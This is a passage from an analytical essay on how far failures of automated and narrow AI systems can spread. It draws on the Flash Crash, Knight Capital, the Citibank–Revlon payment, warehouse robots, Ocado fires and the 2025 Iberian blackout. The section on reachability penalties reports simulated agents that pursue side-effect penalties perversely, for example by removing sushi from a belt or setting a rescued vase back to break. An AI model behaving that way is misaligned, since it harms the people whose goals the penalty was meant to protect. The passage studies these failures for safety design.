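At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. The fund's program kept running until about 2:51, so the pause helped even though the original cause remained. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause had allowed traders to enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC and CFTC (2010), in slides presented that May, also dated the rebound from the pause. The timing makes the explanation convincing, although nobody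 can know what prices would have done without the pause.

The fund's program had already been running for 13 minutes before the final plunge, so someone at the fund who was watching the price could in principle have stopped the program. The plunge itself took only a few seconds, too little time for anyone to diagnose and correct it as it happened. Drum (2010) remarked in the magazine *Mother Jones* that events like this no longer happened at human speeds, which is true only of those last few seconds.

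### When automatic cut-outs can replace people

If people are too slow, designers can have a machine stop the system. This works well when the machine can measure something closely tied to the harm, and when stopping leaves everything in a safe state.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. A cut-out at that limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and its main drawback would have been an interruption in service to Knight's customers.

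The cut-out also has to measure the right thing. Knight had an automatic control on the router, but it limited the price of each order, not the number of orders. It also did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as all 212 orders that caused the trouble did. Many AI systems make mistakes that are even harder to measure. A medical program that wrongly reports a scan as normal gives the same output as it would for a healthy patient, so a cut-out that checks only the output cannot detect the mistake.

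Whether there is a safe state depends on the domain. Williams and Yampolskiy mention a helicopter under AI control that switches to hovering when it flies too low or too fast. Switching to hovering protects the helicopter from bad decisions by the AI system but not from engine failure, since hovering requires a working engine. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel still needed cooling. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

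A cut-out can also protect one part of a system by moving the risk to another. During the Flash Crash, the sudden fall in prices triggered automatic pauses at many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. The firms had to check whether the prices were real, whether they could afford to keep trading and whether their computers could handle the load. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened and they had not yet heard about it. A significant number withdrew from the market completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the shares.

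These pauses were sensible for each firm, but orders to sell kept arriving, and some shares had hardly any buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, some as low as a cent a share and others as high as $100,000. Over 98 per cent of the shares traded in that period changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The firms' safeguards helped to cause the extreme trades, which happened after the futures market had begun to recover.

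The CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers in that market at the same time, so nobody could trade there at a bad price while it lasted. A firm's pause, by contrast, removed a possible buyer and left the sellers active. Devices that disconnect overloaded power lines can create a similar problem for the rest of the grid.

Regulators have since relied on market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading across the whole US stock market. The first halt lasts 15 minutes and takes effect when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 per cent. The MWCB Working Group reviewed the circuit breakers after they stopped trading in March 2020. It concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. This is encouraging, but the group had no comparable market without halts to judge them against.

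The right length for a halt depends on what people have to do before trading resumes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee that examined the crash thought the CME's five-second halt had worked well that day but might be too short after major news. Five seconds may be enough for computers to send new orders, but people can't learn much about an unfamiliar crisis in that time.

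Some systems can't simply be switched off, because people depend on them. If operators also can't easily correct such a system, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a backup that doesn't use AI, and they stress that somebody has to maintain it. Relying on staff to take over by hand is risky, since people who rarely do a task lose the skill and may not know what the AI system was doing when it failed. Automated cars that hand control back to the driver have this weakness, because the software can disconnect instantly and safety then depends on someone who may have been looking at a phone.

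## Whether harm can be undone

If nobody stops a mistake in time, the harm it does in the end depends on what people can put right afterwards. Sometimes they can restore the earlier state, as when an office recovers a deleted file from a backup. Sometimes they can only compensate for the loss. An airline that gave away a passenger's seat can pay for a hotel and a later flight, but a passenger who was travelling to a wedding will still have missed it. And sometimes they can do neither, as when a wrong dose kills a patient.

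*Revisable by Design* (2026) draws almost the same distinctions for AI agents, general-purpose systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It adds a class for actions that change nothing, such as looking up a record. It also considers what happens when new instructions arrive halfway through a task and conflict with steps the agent has already taken. However capable the agent is, only the people who build the tools can make those steps easier to undo, for example by adding a way to cancel an order or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the task.

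Calling a harm reversible means little without saying when it can be reversed and at what cost, because even a complete restoration can come too late. If scheduling software deletes a hospital's waiting list and technicians recover every entry a month later, a patient's tumour may have grown in the meantime. Financial losses can also keep growing until the restoration is complete, as Knight Capital's did while its router ran, and the restoration itself costs money.

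### Reachable states

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, has a more exact definition. An action is reversible if the software, called the agent, can still get back to the earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

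R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any strategy can achieve

where N is the number of steps from *x* to *y* and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever getting to *y*. If γ is 0.99, a state that is certainly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that is a hundred steps away has 0.37, so a slow return counts as a partial loss.

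To discourage irreversible damage, a designer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward. The simplest penalty is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of the earlier state. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which takes account of all the states that the agent has made harder to reach:

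penalty = the average, over all states *s*, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose a room has two vases, each either whole or broken, and nothing else in it can change. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are whole. Once one vase breaks, only two states are reachable, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Once both break, only one state is reachable and the penalty is 0.75. The simpler penalty would be 1 in both cases.

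Relative reachability ranks the two outcomes correctly, but its penalties are not proportional to the damage. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one rules out half of all the possible combinations of broken and intact vases, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all 100 raises the penalty to just under 1. The penalty is also the same for a cheap vase as for a priceless one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, but somebody then has to decide which states those are.

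A strict ban on irreversible acts would rule out some that are harmless or even necessary, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. A penalty permits them if the reward is large enough, but the penalty has to be the right size. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight sizes in tiny simulated worlds and kept whichever led to the best behaviour, but the operator of a real floodgate could not safely choose a penalty that way.

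An agent can also be penalized for changes it did not cause. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, so the agent took the dish off the belt to prevent it. This problem disappears if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but that baseline can create another problem. In a second world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. Under some versions of the penalty, it then put the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

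The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step, including the delayed effects of both. This method still works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They do not claim to have a complete solution, and the exact calculation is impractical outside very small worlds because it compares every pair of states. But their experiments show that knowing an action is irreversible is not enough to judge it. An assessor also has to know which possibilities the action closed off, how much they mattered, and what would have happened otherwise.

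### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why irreversible choices call for extra caution when people expect to learn more later. People can use the new information if they can still revise their choice, so a revisable choice has additional value, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

Suppose a hospital has used AI software to digitise its old paper records and is deciding whether to shred the originals. Storing them costs $20,000 a year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the software made serious errors, and an audit in a year's time will show whether it did. If so, the hospital will need the originals in the second year, and not having them will cost it $300,000.

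| Plan | Expected storage cost | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shred now | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Keep for two years regardless | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Keep for one year, then follow the audit | $22,000 | $0 | $22,000 |

The cheapest plan is to wait, because nine times out of ten the hospital can stop paying for storage after a year. A manager who compared only the first two plans would shred the paper instead. The audit saves $18,000 on average, but only if the hospital hasn't shredded the originals.

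If storage cost more than about $27,000 a year, the hospital would do better to shred the records at once. Waiting would also have no advantage if nobody carried out the audit, because the hospital would then be paying to keep an option it had no reason to use.

### Payments that are meant to be final

Some actions in payment systems are irreversible by design. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) define final settlement as the "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation. A central counterparty stands between the buyer and seller in a financial trade, and the standards require it to complete final settlement on the agreed day. A seller who knows a payment is final can release the goods or spend the money without worrying that the buyer's bank will take the payment back.

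A mistake by Citibank in August 2020 tested how far this protection goes. The bank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting its payments and passing them on to the lenders. According to *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a judgment of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, Citibank intended to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Its staff had to enter this as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that it would stay in the bank.

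The payment software Citibank used, which was not AI, sent money out by default. To keep the principal inside the bank, staff had to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. Three people had to approve the transaction, and all three wrongly believed that one field was enough, so the approvals did not protect against this mistake. The software then showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. The employee clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave. Citibank sent out $894 million of its own money three years before the loan was due, when traders valued the debt at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

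Staff found the error the next morning, about 15 hours later, and that afternoon Citibank began asking for the money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but the managers of other lenders refused to return about $500 million. Citibank sued within a week, and the trial court quickly barred the managers from moving the disputed money.

Judge Park explains in a separate opinion in the appeal, *In re: Citibank* (2022), that people who receive money by mistake must usually return it, but a narrow exception can protect a creditor who was owed it. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, applied this exception in 2021. He let the lenders keep the money because they had received exactly what Revlon owed them, had not caused the mistake and, in his view, had no notice of it.

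On 8 September 2022, the appeals court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the exception did not apply because the loan was not yet due, and because the lenders had good reason to suspect a mistake. They had not received the advance notice required for an early repayment, and they believed Revlon was deeply insolvent. A prudent investor with something to lose would have asked Citibank about the payment, but none of the managers did.

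Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, the transfer was irreversible for Citibank, because the bank could not get the money back without the lenders' consent or a court order. The ruling did not cancel the transfer, since a duty to repay creates a new payment in the opposite direction. Recovering the money depended on facts that the payment software did not control. Citibank knew who the recipients were, a New York court had jurisdiction over them, and they still had the funds. If a fraudster had received the money and spent it, a court order might have recovered very little.

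### Whether reversibility would weaken payments

If any sender could recall a payment within 30 days, Citibank would have avoided the lawsuit, but every recipient would have to treat incoming money as provisional for a month. A dishonest buyer could collect the goods and then recall the payment. A bank that had already used the money to pay someone else might be unable to return it, and the shortfall could spread to other banks. New York's highest court made a similar argument in 1991, in the decision Furman relied on. The court held that a creditor who is entitled to a payment and unaware of any error "should not have to wonder whether it may retain the funds".

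This argument supports protecting people who rely on a payment in good faith. It is much weaker for a recipient who has good reason to suspect a mistake and has not yet done anything with the money. New York's traditional rule already reflects this difference, because it requires the return of a mistaken payment unless the recipient has relied on it so heavily that repayment would be unjust. The appeals court's ruling therefore does little to weaken finality, though recipients of surprising payments now have more reason to ask questions.

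A bank can also delay an unusual payment before it becomes final. Citibank sent principal worth more than 100 times the interest it meant to send, and software could have held a payment that far above the expected amount until someone confirmed it. An hour's delay without a second check would not have helped. Holding every payment overnight would have caught this error, but payments would no longer settle on the agreed day. Holding only the few that look wrong gives most of the benefit and lets the rest settle on time, and the same would be true if an AI system were giving the instructions.

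### Measuring irreversible actions

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI systems take irreversible actions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls and judged that 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, for example an e-mail to a customer. It also judged that 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, a figure Anthropic considers an upper bound.

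The 0.8 per cent of calls that were irreversible amount to about 8,000 in the sample. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, 55 per cent of tasks with 100 calls would include at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic could not check this because it could not reconstruct whole tasks from individual calls. It also could not always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are often easy to recover.

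The figure also counts actions rather than harm, so an unwanted e-mail has the same weight as a ruined chemical batch. It describes general-purpose agents from one company, so it can't be applied to narrow systems. A floodgate controller's commands might all look reversible because the gate can close again, but the released water can't be recovered.

*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible a tool-using agent's actions are, rather than giving each a yes-or-no label. An action with an exact inverse gets full marks. If people can only compensate for an action, its score falls in proportion to the loss, so a 30 per cent loss leaves 70 per cent of the marks. Actions that use something up for good, or have effects outside the system, score zero. An action that people can reverse only within some limit, such as a booking they can cancel before a deadline, gets full marks while the limit holds and zero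 afterwards. The method also works backwards through a sequence of actions from the system's current state, because one step can change the reversibility of another. For example, a deleted file can be restored while a backup exists, but not after the agent has deleted the backup.

### Noticing before the chance has gone

Harm can often be undone only for a limited time. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated world, anyone could correct the mistake of putting a vase on the conveyor belt by picking it up before it reached the end. People therefore need to notice and respond before the time runs out, which may happen long before the damage is obvious.

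Suppose a company backs up its customer records every night and deletes each copy after 30 days. Its AI system for merging duplicate entries starts combining the records of different people who share a name. If someone notices on day 20, the company can restore a clean copy, although it must re-enter 20 days of new work. If nobody notices until day 40, every remaining copy contains the errors. Each wrong merge was easy to undo on the day it happened, but the company may have had no reason to look for it if the worst result was a misdirected letter to one customer.

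## Game boards and warehouse routing

Failures in board games and warehouse routing usually stay local, but for different reasons. Hardly anything depends on the result of a game of Go, and Aguirre counts AlphaGo among the least problematic AI systems. Robots that carry shelves around a warehouse seem nearly as harmless, but a warehouse contains heavy machines and goods that can burn, so the people who run it have to keep its failures small.

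### What a Go program can do

A Go program takes a position on the board and outputs a single move, which is one of 361 points or a pass. AlphaGo and KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, choose the move in broadly the same way. A neural network gives each legal move a probability, according to how promising it looks, and estimates the chance of winning. The program then follows a line of plausible moves to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position, and uses the result to update the average for every move along the line. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

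Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the network, n is how often the search has tried the move, N is the number of tries of all moves from that position, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. After many repetitions, the program normally plays the move it has tried most.

A game-playing program may search through thousands of blunders, but it plays only one move per turn. When AlphaGo played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a DeepMind researcher placed its stones on the board. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after mishandling an unexpected move. That mistake did not carry over to the fifth game, which started from an empty board and which AlphaGo won.

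Under the adversary test, someone who took control of AlphaGo could throw every game and make DeepMind lose a prize and some prestige. An opponent who exploits a flaw in the program also wins only games. The rules forbid taking back a move, so a blunder is irreversible within the game, but it doesn't affect the next one. Developers rely on this when they train such programs by having them play millions of games against themselves, since one side loses nearly every time.

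### A chess robot and a grid controller

Giving a game program a mechanical arm increases the largest harm it could do. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the robot takes one of the boy's pieces and then grabs his finger as he tries to make a move. Four adults struggled to free him. The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022) reports that he returned the next day and finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

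Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot chose a bad chess move. According to International Business Times, a Russian chess official told reporters that the boy had broken a safety rule by moving before the robot had finished. If so, the boy's safety depended entirely on his remembering the rule. The robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident, but an arm too weak to break a finger would have protected even a child who forgot to wait.

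Nothing in the formula above is specific to Go, so engineers could also use the search method in a power grid controller. The position would be the state of the grid, the legal moves would be opening or closing the lines the controller is allowed to switch, and winning would mean keeping everyone supplied.

Using AlphaGo's search to control a power grid would create two new problems. Go's rules are known exactly, so a simulated move leads to the same position as the real one. A model of a grid is only approximate, and if a sensor is faulty, the search may choose a switch that works in the model but overloads a real line. The harm is also harder to reverse than a lost game, because operators can close the line again but can't undo the hours a hospital spent without power. AlphaGo can do little harm because of the game it plays, so an engineer who uses the same algorithm elsewhere can't assume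 the harm will be as limited.

### How robots share a warehouse floor

In many of Amazon's warehouses, workers stay at fixed stations while robots drive under shelves, lift them and carry them to the workers. The Amazon Robotics paper *DeepFleet* (2025) represents the floor as a network of locations with permitted moves between them. A central coordinator gives each robot a task. The robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

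Assigning tasks and planning routes are parts of the same problem. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (2017) defines it as one in which any free robot may take any waiting task, but must then reach the pickup point and then the delivery point without hitting another robot. Always choosing the nearest robot can send too many into the same aisle.

To prevent collisions, a robot can reserve the locations it is about to cross. In one of the *DeepFleet* simulations, a robot must wait if any of those locations is already reserved. Another method plans routes in order of priority. The first robot gets the best path, and each later one must avoid the paths already planned. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose the order. The network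 learned to favour robots in congested areas, and in simulated warehouses the planner completed 25 per cent more work on average with it than with random priorities.

Robots that wait for each other can *deadlock*. If four robots stand around a square and each needs the next one's place, none of them can move. Planners often look only a few steps ahead to save time, and may not find the moves that would free the robots. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (2020) proposes checking whether the robots are making progress and looking further ahead if they are not. Even this does not guarantee that every robot arrives. At a busy crossing, the planner may complete the most work by keeping the main stream of robots moving while one robot waits forever to cross.

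Being able to wait, however, is very useful for safety. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, whereas a helicopter needs a working engine to hover. The stopped robot may block an aisle and delay some orders, but this is much less harmful than a collision.

### Amazon's claim for DeepFleet

DeepFleet is a group of AI models that Amazon trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of its robots. In 2025, when it installed its millionth robot, Amazon announced that DeepFleet would improve the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. Later that year, Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* said that DeepFleet could already help assign tasks and steer robots around congestion. But the same article ends by describing task assignment as a longer-term goal, to follow congestion prediction.

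The paper measures how well four models predicted 60 seconds of robot movement, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that the researchers had kept out of training. The best model's estimate of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4 per cent, and the worst model's by 187 per cent. Good predictions could well shorten journeys, but the paper didn't measure whether they did, so it doesn't test the 10 per cent figure. In October 2026, Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still gave that figure as the company's own claim.

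### Fences, stops and vests

Warehouse robots can hurt people even when their software does a simple job. Amazon's Hercules model lifts up to 1,250 pounds (567 kilograms). In a report in Fortune (2019), the robots moved behind a chain-link fence. A worker who went in to pick up a fallen toy wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and the others slow down or change course.

Before Amazon workers had vests that robots could detect, they marked out the part of the floor where they would be, and the traffic planner routed robots around it, according to an Amazon executive quoted by Futurism. If the planner had failed to avoid the marked area, it could have sent a robot straight at someone. Now the robots themselves detect a worker wearing the vest and, according to Amazon, stop if they get too close. This should protect the worker even if the planner makes a mistake, as long as the vest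 and the robot's detection both work.

A fence does not depend on software, but Amazon is starting to use robots without one. Its Proteus robot uses sensors to move among people while pulling carts of up to nearly 400 kilograms. Davey reports in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push* that the current version works only in dock areas at 25 US sites, and that a new one, due in Europe in the first half of 2027, can cross whole warehouse floors. The sensors may work very well, but any estimate of the largest possible harm must now include their failure near many more people.

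### Two fires at Ocado

The British online grocer Ocado stores food in a dense grid, with robots running along the top. In February 2019 its warehouse in Andover, which had more than 1,000 robots, burned for four days and was a total loss. Investigators found that an electrical fault in a battery charger had set fire to the plastic lid of a robot, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*.

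A burning lid does not have to destroy a building. But Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire* reports the fire service's finding that the detection system had not worked, and that staff were slow to call for help and turned off the sprinklers for a time. Staff tried to fight the fire themselves for an hour before calling. The fire service was defending its own tactics, so it had some reason to stress other people's mistakes. Even so, anyone who had relied on the detectors and sprinklers would have expected a charger fault to destroy a few robots at most.

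Ocado Group's *Final Results* report a write-down of £111.8 million, or £88.0 million after the insurance money recognised by then. The harm also went somewhat beyond the site. Four firefighters needed treatment for slight smoke inhalation, and Fire Safety Matters' *Ocado warehouse fire evacuation lifted* (2019) reports that around 100 people had to leave their homes. Sharecast News attributes the evacuation to fears that a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia might catch fire. It also reports that almost half of the site's 850 employees risked losing their jobs because rebuilding would take at least two years.

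Ocado's customers fared better. Andover was one of four such centres in the UK, and the company planned to speed up an expansion of capacity at another, in Erith, according to The Grocer. None of the other centres used the faulty type of charger. InternetRetailing reports that Ocado's retail sales still grew by 10.3 per cent that year.

In 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's Erith warehouse and started another fire. Ocado had to cancel orders, but the fire damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, according to London South East. Planners reserve paths to prevent such collisions, but a robot with a broken wheel or a faulty position sensor can cause one even if the plan is correct.

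### Injuries while the robots work as intended

Workers can also get hurt when no robot malfunctions. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that warehouses with robots had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially large in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

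Suppose a traditional warehouse has 100 injuries a year, 20 of them severe. With these changes, severe injuries would fall to 12 but others would rise from 80 to about 142, increasing the total by more than half. The total would fall only if severe injuries had made up more than about two-thirds of the original number.

Greenwood's explanation is that robots set the pace. They take over the walking and heavy lifting, but workers then repeat the same movements more often, which raises the risk of sprains and strains. Better routing could make this worse if managers use the time it saves to bring shelves to each worker faster. The study did not assign robots to warehouses at random, so other differences between the sites may explain part of the result.

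In earlier comparisons, Amazon warehouses with robots had higher rates of serious injury. Engadget reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found a 50 per cent higher rate at these sites from 2016 to 2019. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at other sites, according to OnLabor. In response, Amazon cites its own data for 2022, in which robotic sites had lower rates of recordable incidents and of incidents that led to lost working time.

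These figures cover different years, and the investigators may have defined "serious" differently. Simple comparisons of rates also can't separate the effect of the robots from the effects of faster work targets or a different mix of jobs. The Burtch study is probably the best guide of the four, because it distinguishes severe from minor injuries and the company did not produce it.

### What would raise the warehouse's ceiling

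The largest possible harm in a warehouse can depend more on the goods than on the robots. Futurism mentions an accident at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey in which a robot tore open a can of bear spray and injured dozens of workers. Tearing open a box of socks would have cost a few dollars. If the warehouse stored tonnes of a toxic chemical, the largest possible harm would include harm to people living nearby, even with the same robots and routing software.

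The bound also depends on who needs the goods. Suppose a fire closes a medicine warehouse for 60 days, and hospitals hold enough stock for 14. If the warehouse is one of four equal suppliers, the other three can cover the loss if each raises its output by a third. If it is the only supplier, hospitals go without for 46 days, and patients far from the warehouse may die.

If a single program routed goods for all of a country's warehouses and lorries, one fault could stop every site, and other sites could no longer take over from a failed one. Waiting would no longer be safe either, because food would spoil and pharmacies would run out while every vehicle stood still.

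An ordinary warehouse has none of these features, and most of its failures will stay inside the building. But a local failure can still kill someone, for example if a robot pins a worker under a loaded shelf.

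## Power grids, payment systems and weapons

A fault in an ordinary warehouse rarely affects anyone outside the building, because few other systems depend on it minute to minute. Power grids and payment systems exist to connect people, so a fault in either can affect customers far from the equipment that failed. A weapon may be connected to few other systems, but it does serious harm even when it works as intended.

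### Keeping a grid in balance

The wires of a power grid store hardly any electricity, so power stations have to generate as much as customers use at every moment. In Europe, the large generators spin in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second. When customers use more than the stations produce, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

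Suppose ten power stations can each produce 100 megawatts (MW) and customers are using 900 MW. If one station disconnects, the other nine can still meet demand by running at full power. If a second disconnects, the remaining eight fall 100 MW short and the grid's frequency drops. Unless the grid quickly cuts demand by 100 MW, a third station will disconnect to protect its equipment and the shortage will double. Most grids therefore have automatic *load shedding*, which disconnects blocks of customers in stages as the frequency falls.

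A grid also has to keep its voltage within limits. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing lasting work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so the voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing. To lower it, operators can have generators absorb more reactive power or connect *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb it.

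### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, appointed 49 experts to investigate, and they published their final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

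In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid swung in two episodes, each lasting a few minutes. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines within Spain. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the swings took the voltage too low. At 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was within its limits, but only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

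The next 84 seconds went as follows. The more exact times come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises an earlier report by the panel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW and smaller ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
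| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of another 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco disconnects |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
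| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the Iberian grid collapses |

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection. The failures spread so fast because most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. For example, a plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW absorbs only 10 if its output halves, and none if it disconnects. Each plant had been holding the voltage down, so when it disconnected, the voltage rose at the others and their protective devices disconnected them too.

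Some of these devices acted earlier than they should have. The panel found plants set to disconnect below the required voltage, and others that disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. Even correctly set plants could be close to disconnecting while the grid was within its own limits. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts (kV), whereas the usual European limit is 420 kV, and its power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

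Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the cause was voltage control, and that the grid had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommended. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Red Eléctrica had an interest in where the blame fell, but the panel's simulations partly support its account. They showed that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia.

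ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, which fits Perrow's description of a system accident. It fits less well with his condition that nobody anticipated the interaction. Power Magazine reports that the panel found remarkably similar causes behind a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation*, a technical review by EPRI (2026), an American electricity research institute, describes excessive voltage as a persistent problem in Spain that had repeatedly disconnected generators and customers. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied much of its data, so its criticisms of how the grid was run call for some caution.

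Nobody could have diagnosed the problem and connected the remaining reactors by hand in 27 seconds. But the voltage had been more variable since about nine that morning, and EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected it before the collapse. A generator had also become unavailable the night before and nobody had replaced it, so fewer generators were scheduled to control the voltage than on any other day in 2025 for which EPRI had records.

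The scheduling problem matters for judging narrow AI, although the panel did not identify AI as a cause. Suppose a system that controls nothing directly recommends which power stations to run the next day, and an engineer has 12 hours to review its plan. If the plan minimises cost but leaves too few stations running to control the voltage, damage may become unavoidable within seconds of something going wrong the next day. The review helps only if the engineer checks the voltage margin as well as the cost.

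The grid took far longer to restore than to collapse. Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse. Several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, so engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. The blackout had also cut telephone links to some power stations and local network companies, which made the repair harder to organise.

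### Why protective relays usually contain failures

A *protective relay* measures a quantity such as current or voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the reading passes a set limit. Relays have a narrow task and act in a fraction of a second without human approval. Grids could hardly operate without them, because a short circuit can destroy equipment before a person notices it. High speed and a lack of supervision are therefore not enough to make a narrow system dangerous.

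When the Iberian grid fell out of step, relays on both sides of the Spanish border largely contained the failure by cutting the lines to France. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports brief disruptions in a small area of south-west France and no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe. France lost about 7 MW of demand, though one of its nuclear power stations also disconnected. EPRI judges that relays on the lines between European countries have generally succeeded in keeping disturbances from spreading to healthy parts of the grid.

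Automatic switching can also correct a fault without disconnecting anyone. In Sweden in 2022, a fault near a transformer lasted seven seconds, which is very long for a grid. Automatic controls switched, in quick succession, 35 devices that supply or absorb reactive power. The voltage briefly went too low and too high, but according to EPRI the switching helped to prevent a collapse, and no customers lost power.

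Relays meet both conditions for a good automatic cut-out, because they measure something closely tied to the damage and leave the equipment they protect in a safe state. Each relay can open only a few breakers, and engineers can test how it responds to any reading.

In the Iberian blackout, however, disconnecting protected each power plant from high voltage but raised the voltage for every plant still connected. Similarly, share-trading firms in the Flash Crash each protected themselves by withdrawing from a falling market. A relay that guards one plant cannot detect whether the grid can manage without that plant, so somebody has to coordinate all the relay settings in advance.

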